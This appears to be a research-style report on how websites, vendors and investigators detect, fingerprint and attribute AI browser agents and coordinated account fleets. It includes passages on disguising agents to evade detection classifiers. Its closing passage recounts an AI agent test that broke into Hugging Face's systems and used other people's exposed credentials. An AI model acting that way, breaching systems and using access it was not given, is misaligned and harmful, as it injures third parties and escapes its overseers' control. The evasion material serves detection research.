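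Wang and colleagues tested seven products: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. Each product completed 1,000 trials on a test website, divided among booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. Using only browser attributes, it reached an F1 of 0.80 for the seven agents and 0.82 with the students included. Using only behaviour, it scored above 0.99 in both cases.

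Most of the errors from browser attributes occurred because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome, which all run on the user's own computer, produced identical fingerprints on the same Mac. The classifier assigned that fingerprint to Atlas, which produced it most often because the researchers had tested Atlas only on the Mac. For most of the local agents, the number of fingerprints was close to the number of computers in the test, so the attributes mainly described the computer.

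When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, F1 from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser attributes brought it back up to between 0.93 and 0.97. Tasks on a live site vary more than these three, so the lower figures probably better reflect how well behaviour alone would work there.

The researchers also turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, which fully blocked only one of the seven products, Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus in its directory of verified bots, so it probably recognised Manus because Manus identifies itself. The comparison favours FP-Agent, which was trained on hundreds of sessions of each product on the same site, and it did not include Cloudflare's paid service. Still, it shows that a site owner who relies on the free controls will miss most agents of this kind.

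Kang and colleagues tested AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each agent made 30 runs through seven test pages, which included features such as a button that appears only when the pointer hovers over a panel. Thirty people visited the same pages. A classifier based on behaviour correctly identified the specific agent, or recognised a human, every time. TLS and HTTP fingerprints were much less effective at separating the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents, and the F1 score for Gemini was zero with both.

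Kang and colleagues suggest that these three agents may share infrastructure. The researchers may instead have run all three in the same kind of browser, since a developer who uses a vendor's computer-use model can supply the browser it controls. In that case, the network traits would come from the operator's set-up rather than from anything at the three vendors.

The classifier made no errors on 210 runs, but its true error rate could still be up to about 1.4%, even if future visitors behave exactly like those tested. The test pages may also have made the job easier than an ordinary site would. Four of the six agents skipped the last scenario in all 30 of their runs, and the classifier could use which pages a visitor had opened. All the human participants used the same researcher's laptop, so some of the network traits that marked them as human may have come from that laptop.

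The table shows F1 scores by layer. Scores can be compared within a column but not across columns, because each team tested different products and collected different traits.

| Layer | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | 0.54 | – | – |
| TLS | 0.42 | 0.74 | – |
| HTTP headers | Included below | 0.79 | – |
| Browser and device | 0.93 | – | 0.82 |
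| Timing of requests | – | 0.85 | – |
| Behaviour on the page | – | 1.00 | Above 0.99 |
| All layers in the study | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The layers also differ in how soon they are useful. TLS and header traits are available from the first requests, and Kang and colleagues reached a macro F1 above 0.60 after three requests. Behaviour takes longer. In the FP-Agent study, the score levelled off after about three minutes with behaviour alone and after about one minute with behaviour and browser attributes together.

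### Separating the model from the harness

A product combines a harness with a model, and a site can sometimes identify the model. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models through the same harness, Midscene.js, on Wikipedia and Amazon, and recorded only clicks, scrolls, key presses, page changes and the timing of each. On four sets of tasks, the macro F1 for identifying the model was between 0.73 and 0.79, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. For the most recognisable models, F1 was as high as 0.96. Timing was the most useful evidence, especially how long a model waited before acting and how much that wait varied.

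The result did not carry over to another harness. Lugoloobi and colleagues also ran six of the models through Browser Use, and a classifier trained on one harness scored between 0.10 and 0.21 on the other, when guessing among six models would score about 0.17. A classifier trained on sessions from both harnesses scored between 0.74 and 0.81. A site would therefore need examples of every combination of model and harness it wanted to recognise. It would also need examples from its own pages, because classifiers trained on Wikipedia scored 0.30 on Amazon, and those trained on Amazon scored 0.26 on Wikipedia.

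New models are a further problem, since a classifier trained to recognise 13 models will attribute a session from a fourteenth to one of those 13. To test whether a classifier could at least flag such a session as unfamiliar, the researchers left out each model in turn and measured the AUROC. This is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen session from the unknown model as less familiar than a randomly chosen session from a known one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

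Most models had an AUROC above 0.60, and the best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4. Seed-2.0-Lite was one of the easiest models to recognise when the classifier had seen it before, but it scored as low as 0.38 when the classifier had not. At that score, its sessions tended to look more familiar to the classifier than sessions from models it had seen. An AUROC of 0.60 is better than chance, but a site that acted on it would raise many false alarms.

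Defenders can get more evidence if they control what an agent has to do. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoy services that target agents carrying out cyberattacks. To get what looks like a valuable password, the agent must state which model it runs on and write short texts, such as a record of a software change. If the model name is missing or implausible, a classifier compares the writing with samples from known models. The classifier identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. When the researchers told agents to give a false model name, the writing still helped to identify the model.

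Other parts of the decoy reveal the harness. The service can hold a request open to see how long the harness waits before giving up. It can also give the agent a password and see whether the agent later tries to log in with a masked version, which would mean the harness hides secrets from the model. With probes like these, Pasquini and colleagues picked the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. They say they aim to identify what is carrying out an attack rather than who is behind it.

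### Why a match is weak evidence of a common operator

All of these experiments classify agents by product, harness or model, not by operator. In the browser studies, one research team ran all the agent sessions, so the classifiers had no operators to tell apart. The 100% accuracy that Kang and colleagues report means that a site could tell Skyvern from AutoGen, but they did not test whether it could tell one Skyvern customer from another.

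A measure that Pasquini and colleagues use for their decoys helps to explain the limit. They rate each point where an agent must supply some input by the total variation distance between the inputs that two different configurations supply. The distance is 0 if both configurations produce every possible input with the same probability, and 1 if their inputs never overlap. If the two are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guess from one observation is right with probability

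(1 + distance)/2.

A distance of 0.8 between two operators allows 90% accuracy in telling them apart. Two operators who run the same product with the same settings on the same kind of task have a distance of 0, so the best possible guess is right half the time. More data or a better classifier would not help, because there is no difference to find. Evidence has to come from something the operators do differently, such as the pages their agents look for or when their accounts become active.

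In the FP-Agent data, about 96.6% of Manus sessions had the same browser fingerprint. If Manus assigns other customers machines from the same pool, two sessions from different customers will match at least 93% of the time (0.966 × 0.966), and two sessions from the same customer will match just as often. In that case, a match between two Manus sessions is no evidence that they have the same operator.

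Monitoring the network instead of the website can often reveal which agent application is in use, but not who operates it. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied an observer who sees only the encrypted traffic between a user and an agent. The observer identified the agent application with an F1 of 0.87 for known applications and 0.81 when the traffic included unfamiliar ones. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unauthorised agents on company computers, notes that this kind of analysis gives a probabilistic answer and "no attribution to a process or a user".

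A match can still be some evidence of a shared operator when the alternative is all of a site's traffic. The strength of that evidence depends on the false-positive rate, which here is the share of unrelated sessions that have the same fingerprint. Suppose a site estimates a 1 in 1,000 probability that two sessions share an operator before it looks at their fingerprints. The fingerprints match, but 30% of unrelated sessions would have matched too. For simplicity, assume that two sessions from one operator always match.

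Out of a million such pairs of sessions, 1,000 share an operator, and all of those match. Of the other 999,000 pairs, 30%, or 299,700, also match. Only 1,000 of the 300,700 matching pairs therefore share an operator. A match raises the probability of a common operator from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 300, which is still very unlikely.

In general, by Bayes' theorem, the probability of a common operator after a match is

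*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*u*),

where *p* is the probability beforehand, *s* is the probability that two sessions from one operator match, and *u* is the false-positive rate. With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and *s* at 1, the result depends on how rare the fingerprint is.

| Share of unrelated sessions that match | Probability of a common operator after a match |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in 301 |
| 1% | 1 in 11 |
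| 0.1% | 1 in 2 |
| 0.001% | 99 in 100 |

Matching more traits improves the odds only if the traits are not all shared for the same reason. Suppose the TLS values, the screen size and the typing rhythm all match, and each would match 30% of the time by chance. If the traits are independent, multiplying the three rates gives a false-positive rate of 2.7%, and the probability that the match is correct is 1 in 28. But if all three traits come with the same product, anyone who uses the product has all of them, so the false-positive rate stays at 30% and the probability stays at about 1 in 300.

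The assumption that an operator's sessions always match is also generous. If an operator divides its sessions evenly among four products, two of its sessions will match only a quarter of the time. *s* is then 0.25, below the 30% for unrelated sessions, so a match slightly lowers the probability of a common operator, to about 1 in 1,200. A mismatch would be almost no evidence against a common operator.

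### When a fingerprint does separate operators

Linking works best when an operator uses a harness that nobody else does. For example, a firm's own software might wait 37 milliseconds between keystrokes, scroll exactly 410 pixels at a time and time out on a slow page after 47 seconds. Each of these behaviours may be fairly common, but the combination is probably rare, so two sessions that share it may well come from the same firm.

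The site must establish how rare the combination is. If it checks 300,000 sessions that it knows to be unrelated and finds no match, it can be about 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 1 in 100,000 (roughly 3 divided by the number of sessions). With the same starting probability of 1 in 1,000, a match then makes a shared operator at least 99% likely. It is hard to know that these sessions are unrelated, however, since the firm's other agents could be among them.

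Even a rare harness identifies its author more directly than its operator. A contractor might sell the same software to five firms, or a firm might publish it. Browser Use and Skyvern are public projects, and anyone can copy the typing code that makes them recognisable. If a private harness became available to others, a site that had used it to link sessions would have to reconsider those links.

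Agents on ordinary personal computers should also be easier to link than cloud agents, because their browser attributes largely describe the computer. The 56 students in the FP-Agent study had 57 different fingerprints, and the most common one accounted for 12.5% of their sessions. Two random sessions would therefore match at most 12.5% of the time, compared with at least 93% for Manus. Even 12.5% is far too high for a match to prove that two sessions share an operator, and the rate would be higher in a company that issues everyone the same laptop.

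Features that might depend on the source's machine or network can help link sessions to an operator, even though they are a nuisance for identifying a product. Kang and colleagues wanted to recognise an agent wherever it ran, so they reran their analysis without such features, including the JA3 and JA4 hashes and header order. The TLS score fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.71, and the score from behaviour stayed at 1.

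A cookie, a small piece of data that a site stores in the visitor's browser, can identify a browser more reliably than any of these traits. The site can give every browser a different value, so an accidental match is practically impossible. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent, Skyvern and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs locally, kept cookies between sessions, and that Claude for Chrome could inherit them from the user's browser. Crawl4AI and Browser Use started each session with a fresh browser by default. Cookies therefore link some agents' sessions very reliably, but only within one browser profile, and an operator can delete them.

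An operator's instructions may also leave traces in an agent's behaviour. Lugoloobi and colleagues replaced an ordinary shopping prompt with one that prescribed a fixed procedure, and the macro F1 of a classifier trained to recognise the model under the original prompt fell from 0.92 to 0.44. This suggests that two operators using the same model and harness might be distinguishable if their prompts differ, but the experiment did not test that.

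### Updates and disguises

Fingerprints can change even when no one is trying to hide. Firefox gained a TLS extension between versions 136 and 147, which changed its JA4 value. ChatGPT Agent produced several browser fingerprints while Wang and colleagues were testing it, probably because OpenAI had changed the underlying system. Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools within four months. Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on later versions of the same agents, so their 100% figure covers only the versions they tested.

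When a popular product is updated, a site can fairly easily run the new version itself, record its fingerprint and treat it as the same product. It cannot do this with a private harness. When the firm with the 37-millisecond delay changes it to 60, one client seems to disappear and another to appear, and the site needs other evidence to connect them.

Several agents offer a stealth mode meant to make them look more like people, but Fayolle and colleagues found that these modes often made agents easier to detect. Crawl4AI, for example, changed the browser version in its headers while other browser data still showed the real one. In stealth mode, it also reported a nonstandard value for notification permissions. Kang and colleagues expect TLS traits to take the most effort to fake, since that means modifying the browser's encryption software, but they did not test any attempts to do so.

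Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between actions. This badly hurt the performance of a classifier trained on undelayed sessions, but retraining it on delayed sessions largely restored its performance, because it then relied more on where an agent clicked and which keys it used. Retraining requires correctly labelled examples. A site can produce these for any public product by running it, but it has none for an unknown operator's private method of disguising an agent.

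An operator can keep its sessions from being linked by making its agents look like other operators' agents, even if they don't pass for human. They will look alike if it uses a popular cloud product with the default settings. An elaborate private disguise could make the sessions easier to link, because any quirk that persists across them may be unique to that operator.

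## Can coordination between accounts reveal a common operator?

An operator can make each of its agents look ordinary, but it still has to register, pay for and direct all of their accounts, which can leave traces that the accounts share. Twenty accounts that use one payment card, or post the same paragraph within a minute, may have a common operator even if no single account looks unusual. This evidence is stronger when the shared trait is rare among unrelated accounts. It is weaker when an investigator compares many accounts, because even a rare coincidence can occur many times among millions of pairs.

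### Accounts as a graph

Linking accounts can be treated as a graph problem. Each account is a node, and an edge connects two accounts that share a piece of evidence. Accounts connected by edges, directly or through other accounts, form a cluster, which is a candidate fleet.

Suppose accounts A and B share a payment card, B and C have posted the same unusual text, and D shares nothing with anyone. A, B and C form a cluster even though A and C share nothing directly. Including indirect links is useful because an operator rarely leaves the same trace on every account, but a single mistaken link can join two unrelated groups.

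Mukherjee and colleagues built such a graph for Moltbook, the social network for AI agents:

1. They looked for episodes in which at least five different agents commented or voted on the same post or comment within ten minutes.
2. They merged overlapping episodes on the same post or comment.
3. They drew an edge between every two agents that took part in the same episode.

The average episode on a post lasted four minutes and involved about nine agents, enough for 36 edges. The average agent had edges to about 50 others, and 97% of the agents in the graph belonged to one cluster.

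The agents in that cluster don't all belong to one operator. Popular posts attract many agents at once, and Moltbook's agents respond fast. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents in the Wild* that the median first comment came 16 seconds after the post. Mukherjee and colleagues don't claim that an edge shows common ownership. They note that coordination can be innocent, as in a fan community, and they treat the site's own spam marks as weak labels with errors in both directions.

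### Evidence from strong to weak

Shared payment details and infrastructure are usually the strongest evidence of a common operator. Unrelated customers rarely use the same card, and an operator who wants separate cards and servers for every account has to pay for them. A vendor can see these details and the metadata that a customer's software attaches to each request, but a website or a researcher usually can't. A shared card can have an innocent explanation, such as an agency paying for several clients.

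Duplicated text is the next strongest evidence of a common operator, provided that the text is long and unusual. In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) compared Moltbook posts by their trigrams, which are overlapping runs of three characters. They divided the number of trigrams that two posts share by the number that appear in either, and counted a score above 0.8 as a match. Two posts with 100 different trigrams each would have to share at least 89 to match, which gives a score of 89/111 = 0.802. An operator can easily get around this test by having the model paraphrase each post.

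Even accounts that post identical messages may not share an operator. Zhang and colleagues found that 136 agent names had posted the same message a total of 2,411 times, and they treat this as the largest coordinated operation on the site. The message was a command to mint a crypto token called CLAW. Commands have a fixed format, so 136 strangers who all wanted the token could have posted the same text. One person running 136 agents is also a plausible explanation, and we can't tell from the text which is right.

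Synchronised timing is even weaker evidence of a common operator, because unrelated accounts can be active together for many reasons. Zhang and colleagues divided time into ten-minute windows and scored each pair of agents by dividing the number of windows in which both were active by the number in which at least one was. The score was above 0.5 for 160 pairs, and the highest-scoring pair was active together in 61 of 64 windows. That pair very probably has something in common, but it could be a schedule rather than an operator. Moltbook was busiest during North American and European working hours, so agents whose operators share a time zone will tend to be active together.

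Names are the weakest evidence, since an operator can easily vary them and a stranger can imitate them. An elaborate pattern can still be convincing. Zhang and colleagues found 141 agents named `coalition_node_` followed by a number between 001 and 200, which looks like the work of one script. Looser matching rules group together more agents from unrelated operators. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) removed trailing numbers and common endings such as "bot", "ai" and "gpt", then grouped agents whose remaining names were the same. Groups of three or more contained 6,823 of 22,020 agents (31.0%). One of the largest groups, with 125 agents, was "Gpt", a name that many unrelated people might choose.

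### Four accounts and a third of the comments

Li's most detailed case concerns four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, which wrote 32.4% of the comments collected up to 5 February 2026 (131,399 of 405,707). There were 877 posts with comments from at least two of the four. The median gap between their comments on these posts was 12 seconds, and 76% of the gaps were under a minute. Li attributes this to one operator's script working through the accounts in turn.

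The short gaps are weaker evidence of a common operator than they seem. The four accounts wrote 118,199 comments on 5 February alone, more than one a second, and accounts that busy will often comment close together whoever runs them. The gaps also varied more than you would expect from a script with a fixed interval. The middle half ranged from 4 to 47 seconds, whereas comments arriving at random with the same median gap would have given a range of about 5 to 24 seconds.

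The timing of the accounts' activity is better evidence. All four were nearly silent for eight days, made 99.8% of their datable comments on the same day, and then nearly stopped. They also chose similar targets. Between 97% and 99% of the posts they commented on had fewer than ten upvotes, compared with about 60% for other commenters.

Li also compared the meaning of the comments using embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers. Two comments from the same account had an average similarity of 0.157 among these four accounts, compared with 0.258 among ordinary accounts. Li reads this variety as evidence against a single operator, or as a sign that one operator deliberately varied the prompts. But comments from two different accounts among the four averaged 0.160, about the same. Four people with their own prompts would probably have produced four distinguishable styles, so this result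 fits a shared source of text at least as well. Li gives no comparable figure for two unrelated accounts, which limits what can be concluded from the 0.160.

Zhang and colleagues also report that EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts on the site, all about AI autonomy, with scores between about 586,000 and 731,000. Those scores are implausible on a site where the researchers observed about 27,000 agents, and they may suggest a common operator. But another agent had publicly posted code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system, so several people could have inflated their scores in the same way. One operator is still the most likely explanation for the four accounts as a whole, though only login or ownership records could confirm it.

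### Why one study found 13.7% and another 66.1%

Zhang and colleagues found at least one "coordination signal" in 3,734 of 27,270 agents, or 13.7%, over nine days. The four signals were text duplicated under different names, joint activity in the ten-minute windows, numbered names, and agents replying to their own posts. The last signal, found in 1,183 agents, doesn't link two accounts. If none of those agents had another signal, only 2,551 agents, or 9.4%, showed evidence of a link to another account. Only twenty agents had three or more signals. The researchers don't report how many flagged agents a manual check confirmed.

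Lu and colleagues studied a larger dataset, covering January to March 2026, and flagged 115,232 of 174,458 agents (66.1%) as coordinated "puppets". That share is nearly five times the one in the earlier study, but most of the difference probably comes from the two studies using different tests.

| Test | What triggers it | Agents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | More than 847 posts in three months | 410 |
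| Burst | At least three posts in a row, each less than a second after the last | 98,504 |
| Duplication | Near-identical posts from one agent or a cluster of agents | 80,960 |
| Synchrony | More than ten agents posting in the same thread within five seconds | 27 |

Because an agent could trigger more than one test, the volume and synchrony tests flagged at most 437 agents between them. At least 99.6% of the flagged agents therefore triggered the burst test, the duplication test or both. A burst shows that software is posting, as expected on a site for AI agents, and an agent can trigger the duplication test by repeating itself. A single account can therefore trigger either test without sharing an operator with any other account.

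Some of the bursts may be duplicate submissions of the same post. Li discarded gaps of less than a second for this reason. Lu and colleagues removed exact repeats within the same thread and second, then counted the remaining sub-second gaps as evidence of puppetry.

Lu and colleagues manually inspected 200 of the flagged accounts and judged 94% of them to be correctly classified. They had no reliable ownership labels to check against, so this estimate of precision doesn't show that the accounts shared operators, and they couldn't estimate recall, the share of all puppets that their tests found. They suggest reading 66.1% as a lower bound because their text test misses paraphrases. That may be reasonable for automated posting, but it doesn't follow for coordination, since most of the flags aren't evidence of coordination. Requiring at least two signals reduces the share to 37.0% but leaves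 the same problem, because nearly all of those agents had triggered the burst and duplication tests.

The 27 agents flagged for synchrony are the only ones in the table that must have acted alongside other accounts. Each group had to contain at least eleven agents, so they can't have formed more than two groups. But 27 isn't a good estimate of coordination either, because the test can't detect a fleet of ten, and Li's four accounts could not have triggered it on their own. On the same platform, a strict timing rule flagged 0.02% of agents, while the looser rule used by Mukherjee and colleagues put 97% of the agents in its graph into one cluster.

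### The distillation campaigns

Vendors can use payment records and request metadata that researchers studying Moltbook lacked. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid distilling Claude to build a competitor, and the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

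| Company | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing, plus metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure, plus timing that matched the company's public product plans |

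The shared payment methods and the timing link accounts to one another, but they don't identify a company. Anthropic named the companies mainly from metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases other companies in the industry had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms. MiniMax also moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release, but this is weaker evidence because many legitimate customers also switch quickly.

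The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which an ordinary developer could easily reach, but usage varied widely. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so its average was between about 3,400 and 34,000 exchanges per account. The remaining accounts must have averaged fewer than 600. A vendor that looked only for heavy users might have found some of Moonshot's accounts and missed most of the other accounts.

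Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* reports that a letter from Anthropic described 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. On these figures, each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges, or 26 a day.

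The campaign's total traffic would not have exposed it either. It averaged about 440 exchanges a minute, and Anthropic's standard limits let a single organisation send thousands of requests a minute to some models. If each exchange was one request, the rate limit alone would imply only that the operator had at least one account.

The pattern across accounts revealed the activity. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, are much harder to explain as ordinary use.

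### The US advisory and the replies

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusations against these four companies and added StepFun and Z.AI. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes the use of several US companies' models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. It states that the accused companies spread their requests across vendors, cloud platforms and intermediaries, and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked.

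The agencies therefore advise vendors, cloud platforms and intermediaries to share information. If an operator has 3,000 accounts at each of three vendors, each vendor alone can link at most 3,000 of the 9,000. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have already agreed to share information about distillation, Eastland reports, although Anthropic believes that antitrust rules make this harder.

Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's letter in June. Shepard (2026) reports in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that none of the six companies accused in September immediately responded to Bloomberg. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusations as an attack on the progress of China's AI industry.

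China's Ministry of Commerce called the US accusations of distillation baseless. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry describes distillation as a neutral and common technique and accuses the United States of a double standard, saying US developers distil Chinese models too. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations", as reported in CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

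Whether distillation is a normal practice doesn't affect whether the 24,000 accounts belonged together. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times raises a more relevant objection in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, complaining that the advisory provided no evidence. Anthropic did describe its evidence in February, but it didn't publish the metadata or explain how often its methods link unrelated accounts. It also competes with the companies it named, and has asked Congress to penalise Chinese labs responsible for distillation. Its findings could still be right, and the matches with named staff would be strong evidence if they are as Anthropic describes, but outsiders can't calculate an error rate for them.

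### When the accounts belong to a reseller

According to Anthropic, the companies often bought access from proxy services instead of running the accounts themselves. These services resell Claude and other models through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

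This breaks the usual connection between an account and an operator. Suppose a reseller spreads every customer's requests evenly across 20,000 accounts. One AI company supplies 30% of the traffic, and 6,000 small customers supply the rest. The accounts share payment methods and servers, so a vendor can correctly link all 20,000 to each other. But the party they have in common is the reseller, which controls the accounts without choosing what most of the requests are for. The AI company sets the goals behind 30% of the requests and has no account of its own.

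To find that company's share, the vendor would have to cluster requests instead of accounts. It could look for recurring prompt templates or metadata that points to the same software. According to the US agencies, some intermediaries make this harder by automatically obscuring their users' metadata. The agencies also describe Chinese companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, so one account can represent several people.

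The 24,000 accounts therefore shouldn't be read as the combined size of three companies' fleets. Some may have served other customers as well, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 24,000, if any, belonged to the network of 20,000.

### How a small error rate produces thousands of false links

If an investigator compares every account with every other, the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts. A set of *n* accounts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 accounts have 49,995,000 pairs.

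Suppose 1,000 of these accounts belong to 100 fleets of ten, and the other 9,000 each have a separate operator. A fleet of ten contains 45 pairs, so the fleets contain 4,500 genuine pairs in all. A test with 90% recall finds 4,050 of them. If it also has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it wrongly links about 49,990 of the 49,990,500 unrelated pairs. The share of links that are right is

4,050 / (4,050 + 49,990) = 7.5%.

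A test that wrongly links only one in a thousand unrelated pairs therefore produces about twelve false links for every correct one. The table shows how much lower the error rate has to be.

| False-positive rate | False links | Share of links that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49,990 | 7.5% |
| 0.01% | 4,999 | 45% |
| 0.001% | 500 | 89% |
| 0.0001% | 50 | 99% |

A larger platform needs an even better test. With 100,000 accounts, 1,000 fleets of ten and the original 0.1% rate, only 0.8% of the links would be correct, because there are ten times as many genuine pairs but a hundred times as many unrelated pairs.

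Large fleets are easier to find. If one operator ran all 1,000 accounts, they would form 499,500 genuine pairs, and about 90% of the links would be right even at the 0.1% rate. A method that works well against a fleet of thousands may be almost useless against an operator with ten accounts.

### How false links merge fleets

Clustering can make these mistakes worse. At the 0.1% rate, each account has about ten false links. If these fall at random, they connect practically all 10,000 accounts into one cluster, merging the 100 fleets, since on average fewer than one account would have no false links. An investigator who treated each cluster as a fleet would conclude that one operator ran all the accounts in it.

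Even the test that gets about 89% of its links right would group many accounts wrongly. About 90 of its 500 false links would be between a fleet and an independent account, adding an average of almost one unrelated account to each fleet. About five more would join two different fleets, making some fleets of ten look like fleets of twenty. The remaining 405 or so would connect independent operators to each other, creating hundreds of small fleets that don't exist.

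One remedy is to add an account to a group only if it matches several members. In a fleet of ten, a genuine member matches about eight of the other nine when recall is 90%. If errors are independent and the false-positive rate is the same 0.1%, the chance that a stranger matches at least five of the ten is less than one in a trillion. The investigator could therefore require five matches and lose very few genuine members.

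However, errors often aren't independent, for example when fingerprint traits come from the same product. An agent outside the fleet that uses the same software and instructions may match all ten members.

### Alike without a common operator

Moltbook agents could behave alike without sharing an operator, because the site's public instruction file suggested topics, including something the agent had "helped your human with today". Li found references to "my human" in 17.2% of content before the site went offline at the end of January, and in 4.4% after it returned. Anyone who treated the phrase as a sign of a common operator would have linked thousands of agents that had only read the same file.

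The file also included an instruction to wait at least four hours between visits. Four hours contain 24 ten-minute windows, so two unrelated agents that follow an exact four-hour schedule have a 1 in 24 chance of always being active in the same window. A thousand such agents would form 499,500 pairs, of which about 20,800 would look perfectly synchronised. Zhang and colleagues found only 160 pairs above their much lower threshold, so real schedules must have been far less regular. Li found fairly regular posting in just 15.3% of the agents with at least five posts. On a platform whose agents kept strictly to their schedules, many more unrelated pairs would look synchronised.

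Outages can also synchronise unrelated agents. When Moltbook came back online on 3 February, it had reset every agent's login, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Many accounts therefore fell silent together and reappeared over the same few days.

Agents can also act alike because they run the same model. In experiments separate from their Moltbook analysis, Lu and colleagues had agents discuss whether to adopt a convention of stating their confidence and numbering their arguments. Under the same conditions, almost no agents running GLM-5 came to support it, while almost all of those running GPT-5.4 did. If a hundred people each sent a GPT-5.4 agent into such a debate, the agents might support the same proposal in similar terms and look like one person's campaign.

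A platform can estimate the effect of a common set-up by running its own test agents on the same model with the default instructions, and measuring how often they match agents from operators it knows to be unrelated. If the rate is 5%, 500 unrelated agents with that set-up would produce about 6,200 false links. Each agent would be linked to about 25 others, which is easily enough to put all 500 in one cluster. The platform should use 5% as the false-positive rate for this group, even if the rate across the whole site is 0.1%. To link two of these agents, it would need evidence that the default set-up can't explain, such as a shared payment card or a distinctive instruction that isn't in the public file.

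## How can a harmful agent be traced to the account behind it?

Linking accounts may show that they share an operator, but it rarely reveals the operator's name. If the agent runs on a hosted model, the vendor may be able to help, because it logs model calls against an account. Finding the right record is difficult because the victim sees only the agent's actions, while the vendor sees only its model calls.

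Chocron and colleagues designed a way to trace a harmful agent to the account behind it. An authorised investigator puts distinctive content where the agent will read it, and vendors search their logs for that content. In tests, this usually found the right session but also matched many unrelated ones, so a single match is often not enough to justify acting against an account.

### Two investigations of one intrusion

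The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows how little the victim of an attack may know about the agents behind it. Agents broke into the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system working from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). From a log of more than 17,000 events, the company reconstructed the timeline and worked out which credentials the agents had touched. But it did not know which model was behind the attack, or even whether the model was a vendor's or one the attacker ran independently.

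The agents were OpenAI's, and they were taking an internal test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a monitoring tool had flagged network scanning on 27 June. Staff traced the scanning to the test but decided they didn't need to stop it. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's statement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Another internal alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, but at first OpenAI saw no connection with Hugging Face.

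OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. It also told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the hostname of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face therefore had evidence pointing to OpenAI, but there was no standard procedure for using such evidence to ask which session was responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack.

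The accounts that the agents used on outside services belonged to other people, so an investigator who assumed that the account holders were responsible would have blamed the wrong people. One agent had found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. OpenAI later counted four accounts, on four services, that its agents had entered with exposed credentials as part of the incident. The agents used one of these accounts to relay traffic.

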